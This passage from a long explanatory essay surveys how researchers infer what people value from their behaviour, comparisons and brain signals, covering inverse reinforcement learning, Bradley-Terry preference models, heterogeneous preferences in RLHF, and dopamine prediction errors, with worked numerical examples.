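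Suppose a modeller gives each of the four actions (left in the morning, right in the morning, and so on) a reward. Keeping left all day earns two of these rewards, and keeping right all day earns the other two. The two mixed policies, left then right and right then left, together earn the same four rewards. If both uniform policies earn 10, the mixed ones earn 20 in total, so at least one of them earns 10 or more. If 10 is also the best possible, both mixed policies earn exactly 10. Left and right must then have the same reward on each road, so all four policies are equally good.

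Abel and colleagues give a two-state example in which the agent must act differently in each state. They also describe an agent on a grid that must keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. To see how common it is for no reward function to capture a task, they drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, 200 at a time, and checked whether any reward function made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became more different from each other.

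Taking turns has the same structure. Bob and his flatmate alternate the washing-up, so whether Bob should wash a full sink depends on who did it last night. A reward for washing a full sink would also reward him on his flatmate's nights. Promises are similar. What Bob should do on Friday depends on what he said on Monday, so two Fridays that look identical can call for opposite actions.

Reward functions also don't capture what people care about in situations that never come up. A woman may want to be someone who would return a lost wallet. If she never finds one, two policies that differ only in what she would do with it earn the same rewards. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that a preference between policies depends only on the histories they produce.

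The usual way to model turns and promises is to include the history in the state. Bob's state changes from "full sink" to "full sink, and he washed last", so the modeller can reward washing only when it is his turn. One extra fact is enough for the washing-up, but the modeller has to know which fact matters. If she doesn't, she has to keep the whole record, and a record of who washed up on each of the last 30 evenings has more than a billion possible values. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that anyone could learn rewards over histories in general. Adding history also makes the model less informative, as finer outcomes did for expected utility, because some reward function fits anything Bob does once the state includes the entire past.

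A modeller can instead use several reward functions at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of policies that don't randomise, some collection of reward functions picks out that set. In the driver's case, the modeller could give one point for keeping left in the morning and one for keeping right in the evening, and accept the policies that earn exactly one point. This departs from Sutton's idea, because the driver is no longer maximising a total.

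### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Many things people care about do fit a reward function, at least roughly. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer that function from what they do. Most methods assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they usually choose the better option but sometimes slip:

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s. Q(s,a) is the return that the person can expect after taking action a in state s, and β measures how reliably they pick the better action. Suppose biscuits are within reach, and refusing them has a Q of 2 for Bob while eating them has a Q of 1. With β = 1 he refuses 73% of the time, and with β = 5 he refuses 99% of the time. With β = 0 he might as well toss a coin.

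Observers apply the rule in reverse to infer a reward function from behaviour. They guess a function, calculate Q from it, and adjust the guess until the observed actions are as probable as possible. If Bob eats on 73 evenings out of 100, they infer that eating is worth more to him than refusing, however much he regrets it. The rule allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones, because it assumes that what someone does most often in a given state is what serves them best.

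Economists independently developed nearly the same method, called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that both fields arrived at the formula above but explain the randomness differently. Economists assume that the person always picks the best option given circumstances the observer can't see. Bob, for example, may eat biscuits only when he has missed lunch. The same data and formula can therefore describe someone who sometimes makes mistakes or someone who always has a good reason for his choice.

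Observers could predict Bob's evenings by assuming the pattern will continue, but knowing his rewards might also let them predict what he would do in new circumstances. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, so past data contain little information about the effects of a lower tax. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the existing tax and simulated alternatives. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off while raising revenue and cutting emissions. Their prediction depends on the model having the right preferences as well as fitting past purchases.

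Different rewards can produce exactly the same behaviour, even if the choice rule is correct. The table compares the original rewards of the hiker from the first section with another set that also fits everything she does when there is no discounting.

| Step | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gate to slope | 0 | 5 |
| Slope to ridge | −2 | −7 |
| Turning back at the slope | 0 | −5 |
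| Ridge to summit | 10 | 10 |

Reaching the summit earns 8 in both columns and turning back earns 0, so she makes the same choices. In the alternative column she loves arriving at the slope and hates leaving it in either direction. In general, a modeller can pick any number Φ(s) for each state and replace the reward r(s,a) with

r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ the discount factor, averaging over next states if chance plays a part. In the table, Φ is 5 for the slope and 0 elsewhere. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, data on behaviour in one environment can't distinguish between these functions, however rich the data are.

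Analysts often deal with this by adding a convention, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) calls a normalisation. For example, they could fix the reward for turning back at zero, which selects the original column. That would be the wrong column if the hiker really is disappointed when she turns back. The mistake would matter to a bus company deciding where to drop her. With the original rewards, she doesn't mind whether she starts at the gate or the slope, since both have a value of 8. With the alternative rewards, the slope has a value of only 3, and she would much rather start at the gate.

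Sezener's proposal, which equates a person's values with whatever program generates their rewards, is the most ambitious version of this approach. Sotala objected that neither it nor its rivals had defined human values satisfactorily. He argued that animals couldn't evolve to pursue their number of descendants directly, so they evolved to find things rewarding that had tended to increase that number, such as food. A program that generates such rewards might explain why Bob enjoys biscuits, but it would largely describe what was useful to his ancestors, and he might not accept it as an account of what he cares about.

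Sezener's proposal also needs a way to choose among the many programs that fit the same actions. An obvious rule is to prefer the simplest one.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify their preferences. The paper models a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all of the person's skill, biases and weaknesses. Observers see only the behaviour, and very different pairs of reward function and planner can produce the same behaviour.

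| How Bob turns his values into behaviour | What he values |
|---|---|
| Rationally | Doing exactly what he does |
| Anti-rationally, by always picking what he values least | Doing anything else |
| By fixed habit, whatever his values | Nothing |
| With a weak will in the evenings | His diet |
| As the weak-willed man would if his values were reversed | The failure of his diet |

Further observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observers already know what Bob would do in every possible situation. That includes what he would say if someone asked him about his diet, so all five pairs fit his answer too.

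They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits Bob must contain enough information to generate his behaviour. But adding a line or two to a program that generates his behaviour is enough to make it produce one of the absurd pairs. For instance, the added lines could define a reward function that is zero everywhere. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

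A sensible pair of reward function and decision procedure probably takes more information to describe than behaviour alone, because it has to separate people's errors from their tastes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program that only reproduces the participants' behaviour already includes these effects, but a sensible pair must also classify them as errors and work out what each participant would have paid otherwise.

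Parts of this argument are informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible description of Bob takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, rather than prove, that sensible pairs are longer. The problem of reversed values is harder to escape, because reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only two minus signs in any ordinary programming language. Describing a man as valuing his diet is therefore about as simple as describing him as valuing its failure.

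An assistant can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously, either. If it knows nothing about how a person's values relate to their behaviour, whatever policy it follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half as much as the worst policy does.

People judge each other's values and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone, and suggest giving machines a minimal set of these "normative assumptions". Some of them can come from psychology. For example, in 2015 Owain Evans and colleagues built models that infer a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as overvaluing the near future.

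This reply rules out the anti-rational Bob, since nobody believes that people reliably choose what they value least. It is less help in choosing between interpretations that would change what an assistant buys him. Suppose Bob leaves biscuits off his shopping list on Sunday but eats his flatmate's on Tuesday. The list is the better guide to what he values if temptation distorts judgement, but Tuesday's choice is the better guide if people underrate future pleasures when they plan ahead. Both assumptions are reasonable, and psychologists could find evidence for both, but that evidence wouldn't determine whether an assistant should act on Bob's preferences from Sunday or from Tuesday.

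Studying how a person makes decisions might reveal what she values when her behaviour alone can't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Her opponent has been betting as if he holds that pair, and she calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. If we could read her thoughts directly, we could see whether she used the cards or his manner to estimate her chances. But a researcher would first have to work out what the activity in her brain represents.

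### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

Researchers choose a model of human decisions knowing that it is wrong in some respects. *Human irrationality* (2021) used simulations to test how much this matters. In one, a person who looks at most four steps ahead moves around a grid with one reward at the bottom and another at the top. She sees only the bottom reward and goes there. An observer who assumes noisy rationality infers that the top reward can't be much better, which may be completely wrong. Across the simulations, using the wrong model of a person's irrationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Irrationality sometimes even made inference easier, provided the observer knew what kind it was.

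Observers can also be wrong about which options a person was able to consider. A shopper may buy a product in flashy packaging because she had no way to judge the cheaper one on its merits. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) uses this example to show how a robot could wrongly conclude that she values flashy packaging. In the worst case, a robot that misjudges her options infers the opposite of what she values.

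Records of behaviour can also leave out information that people acted on, as Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A doctor may change a treatment because the patient looks pale, but if the hospital's records don't mention this, an analyst may underestimate how much the doctor cares about some risk. They developed a way to estimate how much information might be missing and tried it on intensive-care data. People who are still learning pose another problem, because their early choices reflect what they don't yet know. Most methods assume that a person's policy stays fixed, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) tries to do without this assumption.

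These mistakes may not show up in the output. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) observes that a method with the wrong model of decisions still produces a well-defined reward function, which may not be the person's own.

Mathematical results on how large the errors can get are mostly discouraging. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), methods that assume perfect choices are not robust to any error in that assumption, while methods that assume noisy rationality are robust to many kinds. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that even methods that assume noisy rationality are not robust to a slightly wrong discount factor. An error in β is harmless by comparison, since it only rescales the rewards.

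A small error in the discount factor can matter a lot. Suppose the hiker gets an extra 900 for arriving at the slope and an extra −1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, these cancel exactly, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, and they don't affect what she does. An analyst who assumes a factor of 0.91 would instead calculate a net reward of −10, equal in size to the reward for the summit. Real hikers are unlikely to value a slope this strongly. The theorem covers the worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller.

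In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a tiny error in the model of a person can ruin the inferred reward, but their proof places the error at exactly the actions that the observer happened to see. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. The main condition is roughly that a person who already prefers an option doesn't switch away from it when it becomes more rewarding. They found that even a simple navigation problem can violate this condition.

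Hong and colleagues then tested this with ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed near-perfect play would be wrong about where they were trying to land. As the researchers made the assumed player more like the real ones, the estimate of the landing pad's position improved steadily. This is encouraging, but the observer had to infer only that position, and the experimenters could check the estimate against the right answer. Nobody can do that when inferring what Bob wants from his life.

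### Predicting routes and road crossings

The best-known practical success comes from route planning. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) inferred rewards from 110 million trips and tested them on 10 million later ones. Each stretch of road received a reward, usually negative, and the model recommended the route with the highest total. The baseline recommended the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. It matched the driver's route exactly on about 43% of car trips, while the model with inferred rewards did so on about 50%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the relative gain was 24.1%. In 2026, Rawat and Rust still described this as the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning.

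However, it is weaker evidence for a simple model of what drivers value. The researchers compared reward functions of different sizes in nine metropolitan areas. A function that simply weighted features such as travel time and road type, with about 3,900 parameters in its worldwide version, achieved a little over a third of the best model's improvement. Adding a separate adjustable number for every stretch of road, 360 million in all, achieved about 86% of it. Some of these numbers have nothing to do with values. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly listed a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated stretch, presumably to offset the map's error and not because drivers valued the gate.

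The rewards also predicted less accurately outside the region where the model had learned them, so they only partly pass the test of extension. All the trips came from people who were using navigation at the time. Many of them presumably followed the suggested route, which makes a match harder to interpret. The researchers warn that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' "true latent preferences".

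More recent work has tried to model how people plan more accurately. Standard methods assume that people look ahead indefinitely. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the planning horizon vary from moment to moment. The data came from two computer games. In one, 52 people crossed a busy road on foot, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway. Players in both games chose from five actions at each step. In situations it had not seen, the model correctly predicted the next action 64.7% of the time in the crossing game and 71.8% in the highway game, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for the standard method.

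Kim and colleagues inferred rewards consistent with those from the standard method, so the gain seems to come from better modelling of how people plan rather than what they want. Players with different inferred planning horizons also differed in self-reported anxiety and impulsivity, which suggests that the horizons reflect real differences between them. But both games awarded points for making progress or driving fast, so the players' goals were largely known in advance.

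## Rewards learned from people's comparisons

Researchers can infer a reward function by watching what people do, or by showing them two options and asking which is better. The second method works even for things people can't do themselves, since someone who can't write a sonnet can still say which of two she prefers. In the standard way of aligning language models, described in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), people compare pairs of responses, a program fits a reward function to their stated preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly.

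To get from answers to rewards, researchers need a preference model, which is an assumption about how a person's hidden reward function produces the comparisons they report. Most use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B)), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This is the formula for noisy rationality again, with two options and β set to 1. The person chooses A 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and more than 99% if it is higher by 5.

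The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that each option has one score for a person, whatever she compares it with, and that only the difference between two scores affects how often she picks one over the other. This means her preferences can't run in a cycle. It also means that if she picks tea over coffee 73% of the time and coffee over cocoa 73% of the time, she must pick tea over cocoa 88% of the time. The formula also treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preference. Someone who always picks the longer of two holidays, because counting days is easy, will seem to care enormously about one extra day.

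### Judging a stretch of behaviour

Researchers who train robots often ask people to compare two short clips of behaviour. The researchers then have to decide what the "reward" of a clip is. Three preference models define it differently.

- Partial return is the sum of the rewards within the clip.
- Regret measures how far the decisions in the clip fell short of the best ones available. For each step it takes V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a), the value of the state minus the expected return after the chosen action, both assuming that the agent acts optimally from then on. The regret of the clip is the total over its steps.
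- Change in expected return is the sum of the rewards in the clip, plus V\* where the clip ends, minus V\* where it starts.

Each number goes into the logistic function in place of r, with the sign of regret reversed because less regret is better.

Suppose a delivery van is six moves from its goal. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 50, and the only coin on the map is worth 1 and disappears once collected. One clip shows the van driving three moves away from the goal and collecting the coin, and the other shows it driving three moves toward the goal.

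| Preference model | Score of the detour | Score of the direct route | Predicted share choosing the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −3 | 73% |
| Regret (lower is better) | 5 | 0 | under 1% |
| Change in expected return | −5 | 0 | under 1% |

At the start, the best possible return is 50 − 6 = 44. After the detour, the van is nine moves from the goal and can still earn 41. Adding the −2 from the clip gives 39, which is 5 less than 44. On the direct route, the van earns −3 in the clip and can still earn 47, for a total of 44, so it loses nothing.

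Regret and change in expected return always agree when each action has only one possible result, but they can conflict when results depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a 1% chance of paying $100. Buying it loses $1 on average, so a woman who buys one and wins has a regret of $1, even though her expected return has gone up by $98. People comparing her purchase with not playing will prefer the purchase if they judge outcomes, but will prefer not playing if they judge decisions.

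### Which model fits people's answers

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed the regret model and compared it with partial return in a similar delivery game. They taught participants the rewards as dollar amounts and let them drive the van, then asked each to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 stated preferences from 50 people.

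The regret model predicted these answers better than partial return did, but it was still a weak predictor of individual answers. Its average loss on answers not used to fit it was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses mean that the regret model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the answer a person chose, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for a coin toss. Participants did pay attention to where the van ended up. Among pairs whose partial returns differed by the same amount, they tended to choose the clip that improved the van's position more.

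Knox and colleagues then had a program learn the rewards from the answers alone and checked how well a van would drive if it maximised them. With about 18 to 90 preferences to learn from, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With 180 or more, both models did so every time, though the regret model nearly always did slightly better. These results for partial return relied on a second batch of comparisons, which the researchers had collected only to improve that model's results. Without that batch, its rewards led to worse driving than random moves.

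Partial return also has a problem that more data can't solve. In a simpler game, every move has a reward of −1 until the van reaches the goal. If 2 is added to every reward, two clips of the same length gain the same amount, so the predicted preferences stay the same. But each move now has a reward of 1, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model doesn't have this problem. With unlimited comparisons of every possible pair, it always recovers a reward function with the right set of optimal policies.

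Partial return can also fail because people are too consistent. Suppose a gamble offers an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. It is worth taking, but wouldn't be if the prize were 9. Someone who always ranks winning above abstaining, and abstaining above losing, gives the same answers in both cases. An observer could infer the size of the prize only from how often she makes mistakes, or by asking her to compare the gamble itself with abstaining. Von Neumann and Morgenstern built utility functions from rankings of gambles for the same reason.

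### How the question changes the answer

Researchers can try to get people to answer in ways that fit a model, instead of looking for a model that fits people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, and compared the answers from each with those of a control group.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
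|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to judge by one of them | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

Displaying the numbers changed people's answers, although nobody told them to use the numbers. The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

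Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues couldn't always influence people's answers as they intended. In a version of the game with random teleportation, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people judge by change in expected return, but the only significant shift was toward regret. Answers that fit the model better also didn't always lead to better rewards. People who had learned to judge by partial return did so more consistently than the control group, but the rewards learned from their answers led to worse driving. The researchers attribute this to the identification problems of partial return.

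These results are consistent with people having a stable reward function. The experimenters taught everyone the same rewards in a game, so they presumably changed only how people used those rewards. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the true rewards, so if two wordings of a question produce different answers, an observer can't tell whether the wording changed what the person cares about or only how they expressed it. Bob might choose an evening with biscuits when asked about immediate outcomes, and an evening without them when asked about good decisions. Both answers could be sincere, but a program would learn a different reward function from each.

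Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that people's comparisons are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences. They cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed a system would learn from them, sometimes going against their own judgement to teach it a norm.

Blair, Larson and Law argue in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) that people construct their preferences about unfamiliar situations as they answer. In their main study, 21 people judged whether a character gathering apples among other characters' orchards was behaving respectfully. A chatbot suggested which features each person seemed to be using, proposed others, and asked whether they mattered. Nine more people did the same for dilemmas involving self-driving cars. A language model that had read these conversations predicted people's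 later judgements 9% to 12% more accurately than one that had their explanations but not the reflective dialogue.

The improvement fits the idea that reflection forms preferences, but a simpler explanation is that the conversation brought out criteria people already had and hadn't thought to mention. The chatbot's suggestions may also have influenced the judgements it was meant to predict, because everyone judged the test scenarios after talking to it.

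### When the formula is wrong

People's answers may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but a program can still fit the formula to them. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the program learns in that case. The formula holds exactly when each option has a positive number h such that the odds of choosing A over B are h(A)/h(B). The reward is then the logarithm of h. Drawing the preferred and rejected responses independently of each other guarantees that the formula holds. It may not hold if, for example, someone produced each preferred response by editing the rejected one.

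If no such numbers exist, the program finds the closest fit the formula allows, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. Suppose a woman chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score, as if she were indifferent. If the data never pair A with C, the best fit ranks A above B and B above C, and predicts that she will choose A over C 84% of the time, though she would actually do so 30% of the time.

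A reward function can converge as comparisons accumulate even when its formula misdescribes the choices, so convergence doesn't show that the formula is right. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of choices, one that followed the formula and one that broke it, designed to have the same best-fitting scores. With about 131,000 comparisons, the program recovered those scores about equally well from both sets. But its predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the formula was wrong, compared with 2.8 when it was right.

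Learned rewards can also be less accurate on kinds of requests they weren't trained on. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward functions on four public datasets and tested them on general requests to a chatbot. Training on the same kind of request gave 82% accuracy, while training on two safety datasets gave 74% and 75%. The correct answers came from another reward model, so these figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

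Evidence of real cycles within one person is limited, as the section on utility functions explained, but it is much stronger for language models. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to compare every pair among 50 items many times, in four tasks. In nearly every case the inconsistencies were too large for a single ranking with random noise to explain, and they remained when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed. For instance, in a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

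Chawla and colleagues could often predict new comparisons better by assuming that each answer came from one of several rankings. Such a mixture of rankings can reflect confusion about facts as well as conflicting values. Explaining four of the seven models' answers about which of two cities has more people also took several rankings. Denver was third in two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings and 41st in its main one. A mixture fitted to one person's answers can also reflect factual confusion.

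A model can represent cycles if it gives each option several numbers instead of one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a way to compute a score for each pair of options from their two lists of numbers, so that A's score against B is always the opposite of B's score against A. Three options could then sit at equal distances around a circle, with each one beating the next. But then there may be no best option to aim for. Raheja and Pochhi describe methods for finding a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For a perfect cycle of three, that means picking each option a third of the time, which is rather strange as advice to an assistant about what a person values.

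### People who disagree

Companies usually pool comparisons from many people, who may have different values. Chawla and colleagues also analysed human answers to the car dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment. Three rankings together described the answers best. The first, which accounted for 59% of comparisons, favoured children and pregnant women. The second accounted for 26% and favoured doctors and executives over them. The third accounted for 15%. Because the data pool many people's answers, they don't show whether anyone holds more than one of these views.

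Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show what a single reward function loses in such cases. Even if every person follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the pooled answers generally don't. Suppose equal numbers of three types of reader compare short, medium and long summaries, with these rewards:

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average reward | Share of comparisons won |
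|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but a single fitted score ranks them first because it depends on how often each option wins. Comparisons barely distinguish a strong preference from a much stronger one, because an option with a reward lead of 4 already wins 98% of the time, and a lead of 40 could add only two percentage points.

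The ranking also depends on which other options people see. Another example from Shirali and colleagues has two types of people and three responses. Raising the third response's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reversed the ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no amount of anonymous data is enough to identify the option with the highest average reward. Suppose half of a group prefers A by 10 and the other half prefers B by 5. The group chooses A 50.3% of the time. A group in which everyone prefers A by 0.013 also chooses A 50.3% of the time, although A's average lead in the first group is 2.5. Knowing which answers came from the same person helps. Raheja and Pochhi also report a finding that rankings of three or more responses can reveal types of people that pairwise comparisons can't.

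The problem can arise with only one person. If Bob's rewards are different on evenings when he is hungry, a program that pools his answers will lose the strength of his preferences in the same way, unless it records which evening each answer came from.

### Splitting one score into several

Several methods deal with disagreement by breaking the reward into components. Everyone shares the components f₁ to f_K, but each person gives them different weights:

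r(y) = w₁f₁(y) + w₂f₂(y) + … + w_K f_K(y).

For example, f₁ might measure how brief a response is and f₂ how warm it is. In practice, a language model turns each response into an embedding, a list of thousands of numbers, and a program finds the components by looking for combinations of those numbers that help predict people's choices.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) learns the components from many people's comparisons and then fits only the weights for each new person. It notes that people may not know the components of their own preferences. *LoRe* (2025) works similarly but requires each person's weights to be zero or more and add up to one. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses a standard statistical technique to find the directions in which the data vary most, treats each direction as a separate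 reward, and adjusts the weights to a small sample of a user's choices.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether components predict people's choices better than a single score. Their method splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. They used data from 200 people in Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses, with a median of 225 comparisons per person. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted choices it was not trained on.

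| Model | Accuracy on new comparisons |
|---|---|
| One score, trained earlier on other data | 64.0% |
| *LoRe* | 60.8% |
| Shared and personal weights | 67.0% |
| Shared weights only | 67.0% |

The new method beat the existing score by three percentage points, but all the gain came from the shared part, which amounts to a single score fitted to this dataset. The personal weights added no measurable accuracy, even on PRISM, a dataset of value-laden conversations with people from 75 countries, or for people with more than 250 comparisons. When the researchers fitted personal weights for new users from only five comparisons each, accuracy fell by about one point.

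*LoRe* originally reported much higher accuracies, which Eldagla and colleagues traced to a bug. The paper's published code stored the rejected responses as lists, so they reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around them, while the preferred responses were ordinary text. The model could therefore predict new choices from the punctuation, without any information about what people valued. Correcting the bug reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%.

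These results don't show that people have the same values. Eldagla and colleagues checked their method on 60 artificial users with conflicting tastes. A single score was right 52% of the time, while personal scores were right 91% of the time. They also planted opposing preferences in the PRISM data, and the method found them. It should therefore detect large differences of this kind, but it could miss weaker ones or ones that the embeddings don't capture. People in Blair and colleagues' studies differed widely in what they considered respectful. Perhaps most chatbot comparisons depend on qualities that nearly everyone wants, such as a clear and correct answer.

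### Values or useful axes

Components that predict well may still not be values. Suppose a reader's reward is 2 × brevity + 1 × warmth. If we define S = brevity + warmth and D = brevity − warmth, then 1.5 × S + 0.5 × D gives every response the same reward. We can't tell from her choices whether she cares about brevity and warmth or about S and D, although only the first description is likely to make sense to her.

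Eldagla and colleagues show that their own components have this problem, so they interpret only the total reward. Principal component analysis avoids the problem by convention, since it always picks the directions in which responses vary most, but people may hardly care about those differences.

Naming a component is also difficult. Researchers often have a language model write pairs of texts that differ in one quality, such as fluency, and then check whether a component points in the same direction as the difference between the texts. Eldagla and colleagues made such pairs twice for each of six qualities, using a different language model each time, and compared the two resulting directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average cosine across the six qualities was 0.67, but for repetition it was −0.25, meaning the two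 directions were partly opposite. The reward they were trying to interpret had cosines of only about 0.03 to 0.08 with the named qualities. A label based on such a weak match may depend on which model wrote the examples.

A different approach uses sparse autoencoders to break an embedding into thousands of features, only a few of which are active in any one text. People or language models then describe each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) found features that correlate with human preference, including one for privacy, respect and responsible communication, which sounds like something people value. Another responds to calculations and programming, which is more like a topic.

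*SparseRM* (2025) applied the technique to a test of truthfulness. The features that best separated preferred answers from rejected ones included untrue remarks, but also joking, negation or disagreement, and concluding statements. Someone who wants true answers would hardly accept negation as an account of what she cares about. The negation feature presumably helps because true and false answers in this test tend to differ in how often they contradict something. These features could mislead a program that is judging a false denial or a joke that makes a true point.

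Researchers can ensure that each component is a value by asking people about each value directly. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, start from a list of named values. For each pair of behaviours, people say which fits each value better and which they prefer overall. The program uses the answers about each value to learn a reward function for it, and the overall preferences to learn how much weight different groups give each value. This ties each component to something people can recognise and correct. The researchers have so far tested the method only in simulations, and they have to assume that people largely agree on what each value means.

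Someone also has to choose which values go on the list, and a value left off can only affect the model by distorting the weight on another. Because the total is a weighted sum, enough of one value can always make up for a shortfall in another. The nurse who insists on three free evenings a week could name both her values, pay and free time, and judge every rota by each, but no pair of weights would express her limit.

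## Whether the brain's reward signals define what a person values

Choices and stated comparisons usually fit many different reward functions. Researchers could narrow these down if they could measure a person's rewards in the brain. Neuroscientists have found brain activity that resembles the quantities in reinforcement learning, but it is less clear that this activity shows what the person cares about.

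### Dopamine and prediction errors

An agent that learns by trial and error needs to register when things go better or worse than it expected. The reward prediction error measures this:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the value of the state the agent left, V(s′) is the value of the state it reached, and γ is the discount factor. The agent then adds αδ to V(s), where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Q-learning, a common algorithm that Aronowitz (2024) describes in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, corrects the values of actions in the same way.

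Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets juice, which counts as a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.5 and future rewards are not discounted. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the value of the state before the light stays at zero.

| Trial | Error at the light | Error when the juice is due | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
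| After many trials | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| Next trial, but no juice comes | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.5 |

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from monkeys' dopamine neurons, which release dopamine across much of the brain. The neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. After the monkeys learned that a signal predicted juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and they paused if the juice failed to come. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues showed that these bursts can also cause learning. Rats that already expect sugar after a tone normally learn little about a light presented with the tone, because the sugar is no surprise. When the researchers activated dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats learned that the light predicted sugar.

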